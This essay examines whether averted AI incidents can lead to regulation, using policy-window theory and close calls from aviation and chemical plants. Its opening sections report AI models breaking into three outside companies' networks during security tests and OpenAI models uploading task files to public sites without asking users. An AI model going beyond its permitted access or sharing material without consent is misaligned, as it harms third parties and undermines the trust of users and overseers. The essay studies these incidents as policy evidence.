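# Can averted AI incidents lead to regulation without a public disaster?

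## What averted incidents and policy windows are

Safety rules often follow disasters. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to changes in aviation security worldwide, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) describe in *During Disaster*. An averted incident is a danger that people or safeguards stop before it becomes a public disaster. It does little visible damage, and sometimes nobody outside the organisation involved hears of it. AI companies have recently had a series of such incidents, and the question is whether these can also lead to regulation.

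In May 2026, Google's AI model Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The security firm Irregular ran the test for Google and had not meant to give the model internet access. Google says Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it recognised that a target was real (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026). Google's security staff contacted the three companies but did not tell the public, because Google felt that the breaches did not require it (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). Google confirmed the breaches on September 18 (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). It did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* got in touch, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？*, 2026).

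The disclosure lag, the time between an incident and the public learning of it, was therefore about four months. It is less clear how long Google had known, because Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July, while 凤凰网, summarising the *Journal*, says Google was notified in May.

In July, by contrast, OpenAI announced that its unreleased models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, since Hugging Face had publicly reported the incident a week earlier, so OpenAI had less room to stay silent than Google did. Still, legislators could discuss the Hugging Face breach in July, but had to wait until mid-September to discuss the Gemini breaches.

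### Prevented threats, near misses and contained incidents

Averted incidents differ in how far the danger got. A prevented threat is a hazard that preparation removes before anything goes wrong. For example, programmers corrected two-digit years in old software before January 1, 2000. This kind of success also removes the evidence that the work was necessary, which is called the preparedness paradox.

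In a near miss, something goes wrong without causing serious harm, but would have caused it in slightly different circumstances. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in October 2025 and again in January 2026, OpenAI's models uploaded task material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. Nobody has reported damage from either upload, but if the material had been confidential, the models would have leaked it.

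The Gemini breaches went further and count as a contained incident, meaning a real failure that did limited harm before it stopped. The model had access to strangers' systems for a time, regardless of whether it did anything there.

People with a stake in an incident often dispute how to classify it. Google compared Gemini's conduct to that of an ethical hacker, someone who finds security holes so that companies can close them, and denied that it was misalignment, meaning a model acting against human intentions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also breached outside systems during Irregular's tests, and Irregular says that all four companies' breaches came from the same issue. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) concludes that a supposed string of rogue models was largely the result of one supplier's badly configured test environment. The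 classification matters for regulation because a legislator might restrict models if they are at fault, while inspecting test facilities would make more sense if the supplier is.

### How a policy window opens

The standard account of how problems and remedies are linked is the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon had interviewed people who worked on US federal health and transport policy. Scholars have since used the framework widely and rather loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 of them set out to apply it.

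In Kingdon's account, officials notice problems, experts draw up options and ministers choose among them in three separate streams that run side by side. Any of these activities can come first, and Kingdon rejected the textbook view that they happen in that order.

The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. Policymakers notice some through indicators and others through feedback on existing programmes. Indicators are statistics that show whether a problem is growing or shrinking; a quarterly count of AI systems breaching outside networks would be one. Kingdon thought that indicators and feedback often need a push from a focusing event, such as a crisis. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) notes that even a large event may fade quickly unless it confirms a worry that people already have. This gives some reason to think averted incidents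 could lead to regulation, since a small event that confirms an existing fear may have more influence than its damage would suggest.

In the policy stream, researchers, officials, legislative staff and lobbyists circulate and revise proposals, often for years. A proposal survives if it looks workable and affordable, fits the values of the specialists concerned, and stands some chance with the public and elected politicians. Because attention shifts faster than proposals develop, a remedy first drafted the day after an incident will usually be too late. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution is available.

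The politics stream covers the national mood as politicians perceive it, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. People in power sometimes change their minds, but often no one is willing to act until there is a new government or a new majority.

A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that invests time, money and reputation in joining the streams. Suppose a research institute has drafted a law that would require AI developers to report any breach of another company's systems within days. In an ordinary month, no committee has time for it. When the Gemini story breaks, the institute's staff describe the breaches as a failure of disclosure, which makes their draft the natural remedy. They take it to legislators whose voters have begun to worry about AI. The streams join if those legislators have the votes and are willing to act, but a hostile committee chair would block the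 draft.

AI companies can also play this part. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common disclosure standard and that OpenAI hoped its own reports would "help inform shared standards and regulations". *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites research that calls large technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they help define the problems, offer the solutions and lobby the politicians. When an incident is averted, the company also often holds the only full record of what happened, which gives it a large say in whether the incident enters the problem stream at all.

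A policy window is a short period when the streams can be joined. Windows open in the problem stream when an event or indicator makes a condition look urgent, or in the politics stream when an election brings in people with different priorities. Kingdon also described windows that open on a schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal or a budget is due. Scheduled windows matter a good deal for averted incidents because they open without a disaster. A policy entrepreneur can save a published near miss for a year and present it as evidence when the renewal date arrives, which nobody can do with an incident that remains secret.

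Most policy windows close before anyone has used them. SuperSummary's study guide to Kingdon's book gives three reasons: participants feel they have dealt with the issue, they try to act and fail, or the events that opened the window fade from attention. Opponents can also help close a window. Birkland's 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, observes that after an event one side hurries to attach its remedy while the other tries to slow things down until alarm gives way to talk of costs.

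### Birkland's definition of a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" to mean a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the term to something a researcher could measure. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that is harmful or reveals "the possibility of future harms". The harms fall, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

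**Suddenness.** The Gemini breaches meet this criterion because each happened at a particular moment. Prevented threats tend not to meet it, because somebody has to see a danger coming to prepare for it. When the H5N1 strain of bird flu alarmed governments in 2005, Birkland regarded a possible pandemic as a different kind of disaster from an earthquake, because people could anticipate it.

In the summer of 2026, an AI model breaking into outside companies was a novelty. By late September, four developers had admitted that their models had done this, and OpenAI had published six further cases of misbehaviour. As cases accumulate, each new one matters less as an event, and the running total starts to serve as an indicator. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp line between events and indicators, and argue that indicators that mount quickly can force an issue onto the agenda much as a disaster does.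 They also cite research finding that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, but accumulated experience does.

An averted incident can satisfy the harm clause of Birkland's definition, which covers events that only suggest harm to come. A breach that damaged nothing therefore qualifies if it shows what a more persistent model could do. Google's comparison with ethical hacking bears on this clause because, if the conduct was benign, it revealed no future harm.

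**A definable place or community.** The Gemini case fits this clause poorly. An oil spill harms a particular coastline and the people who fish there. Google has not named the three companies, and almost anyone with a computer network is at risk from the next such breach, which makes the group too large and scattered to organise easily. Hugging Face fits much better because it is a named victim with a public voice.

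**Simultaneous knowledge.** An incident that is contained quietly does not meet this condition. Google, Irregular and the three companies knew about the Gemini breaches while the public did not. A confidential report to a regulator would not meet it either, since officials would know about the incident and voters would not. Birkland includes the condition because people who would prefer to keep a problem small lose control of it when everyone finds out at once. Secrecy gives them time to act first. By the time the Gemini story came out, Irregular could tell Sabin that it had resolved all known issues on its side "weeks ago", and it is harder to argue for a new law once a problem has been fixed.

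Late disclosure can partly repair this. The public and most politicians heard about Gemini at the same time, on September 18, so the disclosure was arguably a potential focusing event itself, though the news was staler than it would have been in May. An incident can't become a focusing event while it remains undisclosed, and this one was not disclosed until a newspaper called.

Birkland's definition covers "potential" focusing events, since nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract or what will come of it. Birkland has argued that the effects show up over the following two years, which for the Gemini disclosure means until September 2028. An event can also have political influence without meeting the definition. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that Covid-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and yet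 it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the news media. An averted incident that doesn't meet the definition can't lead to regulation by the route that disasters usually take, but it can still reach the agenda through an indicator if somebody is counting such incidents.

### From attention to a rule in force

Claims that an incident "led to regulation" often run together several quite different outcomes. Five stages keep them apart.

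| Stage | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| Attention | The news media, the public or politicians are discussing the incident |
| Official agenda | A legislature or agency has taken up the problem, for instance in a hearing |
| Formal proposal | Someone with the authority to do so has put forward a bill or a draft rule |
| Adoption | The legislature or agency has approved it |
| Binding rule in force | The duty applies, and those who breach it face legal consequences |

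An issue can stall at any of these stages. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States regularly win attention and a place on the agenda but seldom change policy. One reason is that the obstacles differ from stage to stage. Signé describes a revision of Kingdon's framework that splits his single window into two. In the "agenda window", policy entrepreneurs join a problem to a solution and produce a proposal. The proposal then needs a "decision window", where party numbers and veto powers decide whether it passes. A frightening incident helps a great deal with the agenda window but perhaps does little to overcome a veto. Even after a law is adopted, practice can fall well short of what it prescribes.

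In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. TechSpot mentions the bill in the same article as the Gemini breaches, but it was a formal proposal at most, and the shared month is no evidence that the breaches caused it. OpenAI's new disclosure procedure does not qualify as even the lowest level of regulation, because it is a voluntary promise that OpenAI can withdraw and that binds no other laboratory. Under the procedure, the company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days, with longer periods for cases that need investigation or involve third parties.

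## Aviation close calls and the first reporting systems, 1968 to 1988

Voluntary schemes for reporting incidents in US aviation go back to the early 1940s, but according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, they produced less than people had hoped. The main reason was that pilots hesitated to describe their own errors to an authority that could punish them.

### The 1968 study of near midair collisions

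In a near midair collision, two aircraft pass dangerously close in flight. Since 1959, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes US aviation rules and penalises people who break them, had encouraged pilots to report such incidents, but it believed that many kept quiet for fear of punishment.

On January 1, 1968, the FAA began a one-year study of near midair collisions and offered immunity to anyone involved in a reported near collision. Under the terms in the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the agency would take no action against the pilots or controllers, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. It would also withhold the report and the names from the public if the person reporting asked in writing.

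In July 1969 the FAA reported that most of the hazardous near misses had happened in crowded airspace near large airports, where flights under air traffic control mixed with flights navigating by sight. Two weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, released a study of the 38 midair collisions in 1968. Most had happened in uncrowded airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control, and all 71 people killed were in private or other non-airline aircraft. Near misses were therefore a poor guide to where most collisions happened, though they may have been a better guide to the danger for airline passengers.

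Starting in 1970, the FAA created terminal control areas, zones around busy airports that pilots could enter only with a controller's permission. This remedy fits the near-miss study much better than it fits the collision study. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) also states that the agency had already begun some changes after the 1968 study. The FAA extended the immunity to the end of 1971 to measure whether those changes worked.

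Collisions added to the pressure from the study. In a 1969 letter, the NTSB pointed to several recent ones between airliners and small aircraft near airports. Then on September 9, 1969, an Allegheny Airlines DC-9 and a small Piper collided near Fairland, Indiana, killing 83 people, and the NTSB blamed the mixing of controlled and uncontrolled traffic. The near misses helped identify the problem, but they probably would not have led to the new zones so quickly without the deaths.

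*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how the FAA concluded from this period that people's willingness to report depended heavily on whether the agency could protect their anonymity. The FAA's annual totals are a weak check on this judgement because, before 1985, its database left out reports that inspectors had not investigated. Pilots believed that the FAA had failed to share the data from the study and had manipulated or omitted some of it.

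### TWA flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in cloud and strong winds. The controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles out, on a route without clearly defined minimum altitudes. The crew briefly discussed a higher minimum shown on their chart, but the captain took the clearance to mean they could descend to the initial approach altitude. They descended to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport, and hit Mount Weather, Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

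The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) gives the decision to descend as the probable cause, and attributes it to unclear procedures that led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities. It also lists the FAA's slowness to resolve confusion over terminology as a contributing factor, because the agency had known about the problem for several years.

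Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. The crew reported the ambiguous chart through United's new internal programme for anonymous safety reports, and the airline's other pilots heard about the danger. According to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), in NASA's safety bulletin CALLBACK, the FAA was told too, though the warning is sometimes said to have stayed inside the airline. There was no accepted way to get the warning to other airlines quickly.

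The near miss and the crash are an unusually close comparison because they involved the same hazard at the same place. The near miss led to a warning within one company and a notice to the regulator, while the crash led to a federal investigation, 14 safety recommendations and, within about four months, a national reporting programme. Only six weeks separated the two events, which is a short time for a near miss to change anything, so the FAA's years of inaction on the underlying confusion are stronger evidence that warnings alone were not enough.

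The idea of a reporting programme predated the crash, though. The FAA had already run one for near collisions, United had its own, and NASA researchers were studying human error in aviation. Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar had also assigned a task force of senior pilots to study air safety, and a reporting programme became one of its main recommendations. In Kingdon's terms, much of the solution was already in the policy stream. The United near miss became much more influential after the crash, because investigators could point to a warning that might have saved 92 people. After its investigation, the NTSB recommended an incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

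The FAA announced its programme on April 8, 1975. *FAA History Lesson* (2008) recounts that it was the first such immunity scheme to cover more than near collisions. It excluded accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Most aviation organisations opposed it because the reports would go to the agency that disciplined their members.

The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to act as an "honest broker". Pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the scheme after the FAA accepted some changes, including removing airlines' names from the database. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started on April 15, 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

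### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Eisenbraun sets out the procedure as it operated in the early years:

1. A pilot, controller or other witness sends NASA a report on a form with a detachable strip that identifies the sender.
2. A lawyer with aviation experience or a pilot at NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA passes crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the NTSB, with a copy to the FAA. These are the only reports that leave NASA with the sender's name.
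3. NASA staff look for any urgent threat to safety and give those reports priority. An analyst telephones the sender if something needs explaining, which happened with about 16% of reports.
4. The analyst sends the strip back as proof of filing and blots out anything else that could identify the sender. NASA's goal was to finish this within 72 hours.
5. The anonymous version goes into a database, which NASA searches for trends. NASA destroys the original after 45 days.

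NASA conceals the reporter's identity, and FAA rules prohibit the FAA from using the report to discipline anyone, except for crimes and accidents. The FAA also offers a limited waiver of penalties, which matters when it learns about a violation from another source. At first, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident.

In March 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver. He told Congress that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had reportedly given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified.

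Pilots, controllers and business aircraft owners objected. The system was receiving over 5,000 reports a year, when its designers had expected 2,000, and they credited the waiver. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency had not asked NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. Bond's figures do show that the waiver hampered enforcement, but the FAA was responsible for part of that effect.

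The two sides compromised later that year. The waiver now covers only the person who files the report, and the FAA can still record a violation even though it imposes no penalty. Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* lists the current conditions: the person must report within 10 days, the violation must be inadvertent and not criminal, and nobody can use the waiver more than once in five years.

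NASA shares the results with regulators and the public without naming the reporters. It publishes studies and bulletins, and alerts people who can fix specific hazards. In 1979, for example, its alerts led airports to resurface a dangerously slick runway and chart makers to correct out-of-date charts. By 1996 the system had processed more than 338,000 reports and issued over 2,500 alerts. According to CALLBACK, it had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

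### More reports, less publicity

The anonymity that helps persuade pilots to report also makes it hard for a report to become a focusing event, because a newspaper can do little with an unnamed crew at an unnamed airline. This is less of a problem for remedies that don't require a law, such as a new chart or a better runway surface. But when the remedy is expensive and the industry opposes it, somebody has to put pressure on the regulator.

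The number of confidential reports is not a very useful indicator either. Reports to the ASRS rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997. Most of the increase presumably came from pilots learning about the system and trusting it, since flying had not become ten times as dangerous.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. The threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. They suggest that policymakers who want both may need separate systems, and anyone writing AI reporting rules faces the same choice.

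### The published counts, Cerritos and the 1987 law

The FAA's own count of near midair collisions was public, and in the 1980s it became a political issue. In 1981 the government fired about three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers for striking. The FAA later cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project doubted this. It used the Freedom of Information Act to get the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached the agency's database.

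Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, describes what followed. The FAA found that some reports had gone uninvestigated and that others had never reached headquarters. From January 1985 it logged every report on arrival, and it revised the earlier figures sharply upward:

| Year | Near collisions first reported by the FAA | Revised figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 | 286 | 475 |
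| 1984 | 299 | 589 |

The original figures had looked almost flat, but the revised ones rose 24% in a year. The 1985 total was 777, although the FAA insisted that figures from before and after the change were not comparable. In June 1985 a House subcommittee held a hearing on near midair collisions. An indicator built from averted incidents had therefore reached the official agenda, with the help of a group willing to search for the data.

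The indicator had weaknesses. A report counted as a near miss if the pilot believed one had occurred, whatever the distance between the aircraft. The FAA also saw no statistical correlation between near misses and collisions. There were 24 midair collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years, and none involved an airline.

That argument became much harder to make on August 31, 1986, when a private plane and an Aeromexico DC-9 collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles. The crash killed 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. Reporters immediately asked the FAA for its near-collision records. The Los Angeles Times' *Close Calls Increase in State Skies* (1986) reported that pilots had described 709 near collisions in California since 1981, including 155 in which the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other. The number reported each year rose from 76 in 1982 to 188 in 1985. These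 figures made Cerritos look like the result of a trend officials had been watching for years.

The counts kept rising after the crash. Near collisions in which a commercial aircraft came within 100 feet of another aircraft rose from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986. The NTSB called this increase "most significant", and it was one of the Board's reasons for recommending in May 1987 that the FAA reduce air traffic that summer. In December 1987 Congress passed a law requiring larger airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment, which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA had been developing this equipment since well before Cerritos, so once again a solution was available when the crash happened.

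The Cerritos crash was probably the decisive cause of the law. By mid-1985, the near-miss counts had led to a hearing and better record-keeping, but no equipment requirement. Congress adopted one within 16 months of the crash. Still, the counts likely made the crash more persuasive. Cairney and Zahariadis argue that events hold political attention longer when they confirm an existing worry, and Congress had already been worried about near collisions for over a year.

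The timing also helped supporters of the law. *Air Traffic Control*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 2,610 near-collision reports from 1986 to 1988, of which 1,158 involved commercial carriers. The commercial cases rose substantially in 1987 and then fell in 1988, so Congress would have had less reason to act on the same indicator a year later.

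## Chemical leaks that stopped short of another Bhopal, 1984 to 2026

On December 3, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Early counts ranged from 2,000 to 2,500 deaths. The Center for Effective Government's *Lessons of Bhopal* cites a 2004 Amnesty International estimate that the gas killed another 15,000 people in the following years.

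Union Carbide also made MIC in the United States, at Institute, West Virginia, nine miles from the state capital. Institute has since had several accidents, which neighbours, journalists and politicians have compared with Bhopal.

### The 1985 leak at Institute and the right-to-know law

Union Carbide had a warning about its Institute plant before Bhopal. An internal memo dated September 11, 1984 warned that a runaway reaction, one that its own heat speeds up beyond control, could cause "a catastrophic failure in the storage tanks". The memo became news in January 1985, when Representative Henry Waxman, who chaired a House subcommittee on health and the environment, described it at a news conference. The Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* reports that Waxman accused both the company and the government of ignoring warnings. As with the United crew's report before the crash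 of TWA flight 514, a disaster made an earlier warning politically useful, although Bhopal was on another continent.

Union Carbide stopped making MIC-based pesticides at Institute for five months after Bhopal. It spent about $5 million on safety in the MIC unit and resumed production in May 1985, according to a National Academies account. In August the plant leaked a different pesticide ingredient, aldicarb oxime. Mike Tony of the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* reports that at least 135 people went to hospital. This was a contained incident with tiny harm compared with Bhopal.

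In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires companies to tell federal, state and local governments which hazardous chemicals they store, use and release. It also requires local committees to plan for emergencies, but gives them no power to review a plant's safety programme.

Bhopal might well have produced a law by itself, since a House subcommittee chairman was already pressing the issue in January 1985. The Institute leak probably added proof that American plants were vulnerable too. After Bhopal, people could blame conditions in India, and one assessment quoted in the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts Bhopal's procedures "well below the safety standards" at Institute. But the 1985 leak happened at the supposedly better plant, three months after an expensive safety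 programme. Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, credits the two events together with focusing the American public on the risk at home. This contemporary judgement doesn't establish whether Congress would have passed a weaker law, or none, without the second leak.

### The 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience

Some companies stopped storing MIC after Bhopal. DuPont began producing it at a Texas plant only as needed and using it up immediately. The successive owners of the Institute plant studied similar methods but did not adopt them, variously because of cost, difficulty of control and damage to the product. By 2008 Institute, then owned by Bayer CropScience, was the only US site that stored and used large quantities of MIC.

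This history comes from *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Congress created it in 1990 and modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, after growing frustration with how other agencies investigated such accidents, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*.

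In August 2008 Bayer was restarting a unit that made methomyl, an insecticide, after a long shutdown. It had installed a new control system and replaced a pressure vessel called the residue treater, which broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent. The CSB reconstructed what went wrong:

1. Bayer restarted the unit without testing and calibrating the equipment, and without training the operators properly on the new controls.
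2. Because of equipment problems, much of the methomyl failed to crystallise, so the leftover solvent contained far more of it than usual.
3. Operators pumped this mixture into the residue treater before filling the vessel with clean solvent and heating it, as the written procedure required. Staff had bypassed safety devices that would have prevented this.
4. The methomyl decomposed in a runaway reaction and produced more gas than the emergency vent could release.

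Control room staff sent two employees to find out why the pressure was rising. The vessel burst at about 10:35 p.m. on August 28, as they approached it. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. The fire burned for more than four hours, and the authorities told about 40,000 people to stay indoors.

A tank of MIC stood about 70 feet from the vessel. ISHN's *Déjà vu* reports that CSB chairman John Bresland said the tank held more than 13,000 pounds of the chemical, the same one that leaked at Bhopal. The tank survived undamaged. A steel mesh blanket shielded it from flying debris and heat.

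Both luck and safeguards protected the tank. The blanket worked well against heat and small fragments, but its designers had planned the supporting frame only for the blanket's weight and the wind. The CSB calculated that the frame offered only marginal protection against a large fragment. The 5,700-pound vessel happened to fly northeast, away from the tank. If it had struck the shield just above the tank, it might have broken a vent pipe and released MIC vapour.

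Bayer said no toxic chemicals had escaped because the fire had consumed them. But the only air monitors placed where they could detect a leak weren't working that night, so nobody could check Bayer's claim.

### Bayer's use of security law

A federal law on port security lets companies restrict information that would endanger transport if it became public. In January 2009 a Bayer safety manager emailed the Coast Guard to propose a discussion that might "possibly discourage" the CSB from seeking such information. In March Bayer told the CSB that the law covered many of the documents Bayer had already handed over, and asked for them back to mark them as restricted. The CSB refused but had to delay a planned public meeting. After consulting the Coast Guard, it concluded that Bayer's claim had no basis.

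On April 21, Bayer CropScience's president, William Buckner, conceded to a House subcommittee that the company's effort was "motivated, in part, by a desire to prevent that public debate" about MIC. More than 250 people came to the CSB's meeting in Institute a week later.

Bayer could not have hidden the explosion, which broke windows up to seven miles away. But the public could learn how close it had come to something much worse only from an investigator with access to the plant and its records. The CSB was there because of the explosion. If the operators had relieved the pressure in time, the MIC tank would still have been next to a badly run unit, and probably no outsider would have examined either.

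### Company decisions and public rules after the explosion

The changes at Institute are easy to mistake for regulation, because companies and governments were acting at the same time.

| Date | Company decisions | Public decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2009 | | A House committee asks the CSB how to reduce the danger from MIC |
| August 2009 | Bayer says it will cut MIC storage by 80% and abandon methomyl production at Institute | |
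| October 2009 | | Congress limits the use of the security label and funds a study of alternatives to MIC |
| August 2010 | Bayer stops storing MIC in the tank near the explosion | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Bayer agree to phase out aldicarb, another MIC-based pesticide |
| January 2011 | Bayer says it will end all MIC production and storage by mid-2012 | The CSB recommends that West Virginia oversee chemical plants more closely |

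Residents went to court in early 2011 to stop Bayer from restarting its rebuilt MIC unit, and in March the company gave up MIC production at Institute for good, sooner than it had planned.

The 2009 federal law forbids companies to use the security label to conceal violations, prevent embarrassment or withhold information that doesn't need protection. The explosion and Bayer's conduct afterwards clearly helped cause it. West Virginia also passed an accident notification law that gives officials 30 minutes to warn the public once they have information that affects public safety. Both laws were binding, but they dealt with information, and no new rule limited how much MIC a plant could store.

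The CSB credits concern among residents, local regulators and Congress with making Bayer reconsider MIC. Bayer also had commercial reasons. In May 2009 the EPA effectively banned carbofuran, an MIC-based pesticide made at the site, because of its risks to consumers, workers and wildlife. After the aldicarb agreement, two of the four pesticides that used MIC at Institute were being phased out under pesticide rules. The near miss likely hastened the end of MIC storage, but MIC was already becoming less valuable to Bayer.

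The Chemical Safety Board's main proposal for West Virginia was a programme like the one in Contra Costa County, California, where plants must submit safety plans and undergo county inspections. The recommendation was in the headline of the board's press release, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011). The state had not created the programme by January 2014, when a leak at Freedom Industries contaminated the drinking water of hundreds of thousands of people. West Virginia's legislature then passed a law on storage tanks within about two months.

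### Torrance and the acid ban that failed

On February 18, 2015, flammable vapours built up in a pollution-control device at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, near Los Angeles, and exploded. A large piece of debris narrowly missed a tank containing tens of thousands of pounds of modified hydrofluoric acid, according to the Chemical Safety Board. Refineries use this acid to make high-octane gasoline, and the modified form contains an additive meant to shrink any toxic cloud. CBS News' *Feds* reports that the debris weighed 80,000 pounds and missed the tank by a few feet. ExxonMobil denied that the explosion had ever created a risk of an acid release.

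The CSB had much less evidence at Torrance than at Institute. AIHA (2017), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that ExxonMobil did not answer the CSB's requests for information about the acid safeguards, and that the CSB issued subpoenas and went to federal court to enforce them. The CSB published its report on the explosion in May 2017, but according to its investigation page, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion*, it had yet to evaluate the near miss. The CSB could say that a rupture was possible, but it had no equivalent of the Bayer analysis, which identified the pipe that might have broken.

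Residents campaigned to ban the acid. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air regulator, spent more than two years working on a rule to phase it out at Torrance and at a Valero refinery in nearby Wilmington, the only two refineries in California that used it. In September 2019 its board dropped the proposed ban and accepted promises of extra safeguards from the refineries. ExxonMobil had sold the Torrance refinery in July 2016, so a different owner made the promises for that site. The near miss therefore led to work on a rule, but the regulator never adopted one.

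One possible reason for the difference is that most people had heard of the MIC leak at Bhopal but not of any hydrofluoric acid disaster. Bresland could explain the danger at Institute by mentioning Bhopal, while campaigners in Torrance had to describe a toxic cloud that their neighbours had never seen. This fits Cairney and Zahariadis's point about existing fears.

There are other explanations, though. The Institute explosion killed two people and the Torrance explosion killed none. Bayer was giving up products with a doubtful future, whereas the refineries would have had to replace a process central to their business. Bayer's president also admitted to Congress that the company had tried to prevent a debate, which made Bayer easy for legislators to criticise.

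At Institute, the memory of Bhopal helped bring about a congressional hearing, a study and a law against misusing secrecy, but even there it did not produce a rule against storing MIC. The 1986 law was much broader, but Congress passed it within two years of the thousands of deaths at Bhopal. The chemical cases suggest that the memory of a disaster helps a near miss reach the official agenda, but they offer little evidence that it can get a dangerous substance banned.

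### Near misses in US and European rules

The main US rules on chemical accidents require companies to investigate near misses, but mostly not to disclose them. The EPA's Risk Management Program applies to roughly 12,000 facilities (Minovi, 2026, *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*). Most of them must investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or "could reasonably have" caused one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has a similar requirement. But the accident history that a plant submits to the EPA covers only releases that caused deaths, injuries, significant damage or measures such as evacuations. A company can therefore comply fully with the law by investigating a near miss and keeping the report on file, without telling the public about it.

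In 2017 the EPA tried to strengthen these investigations with a rule that required plants to look for the root causes of near misses as well as accidents. Root causes are the failures of management or design behind the immediate fault. According to the EPA's history of the programme, most of the 2017 rule never took effect, and the agency rescinded or modified some of it in 2019. The 2024 rule restored the root-cause requirement, but only for accidents serious enough to report.

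The European Union's rules on chemical accidents are named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released toxic dioxin in 1976. The current Seveso III Directive, from 2012, requires operators of the most hazardous sites to have procedures for reporting and investigating near misses, especially when protective equipment fails. National governments must notify the European Commission of accidents above set thresholds, such as a death or a large release. They should also notify it of near misses below these thresholds that they consider technically instructive.

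The Seveso system therefore provides a way to report near misses outside the company, which the US rules lack. However, this reporting depends on a government's judgement. The Commission's public database also does not name the plants, so its entries, like NASA's anonymous aviation reports, are unlikely to become focusing events.

### The 2024 rule and the Chemical Safety Board in late 2026

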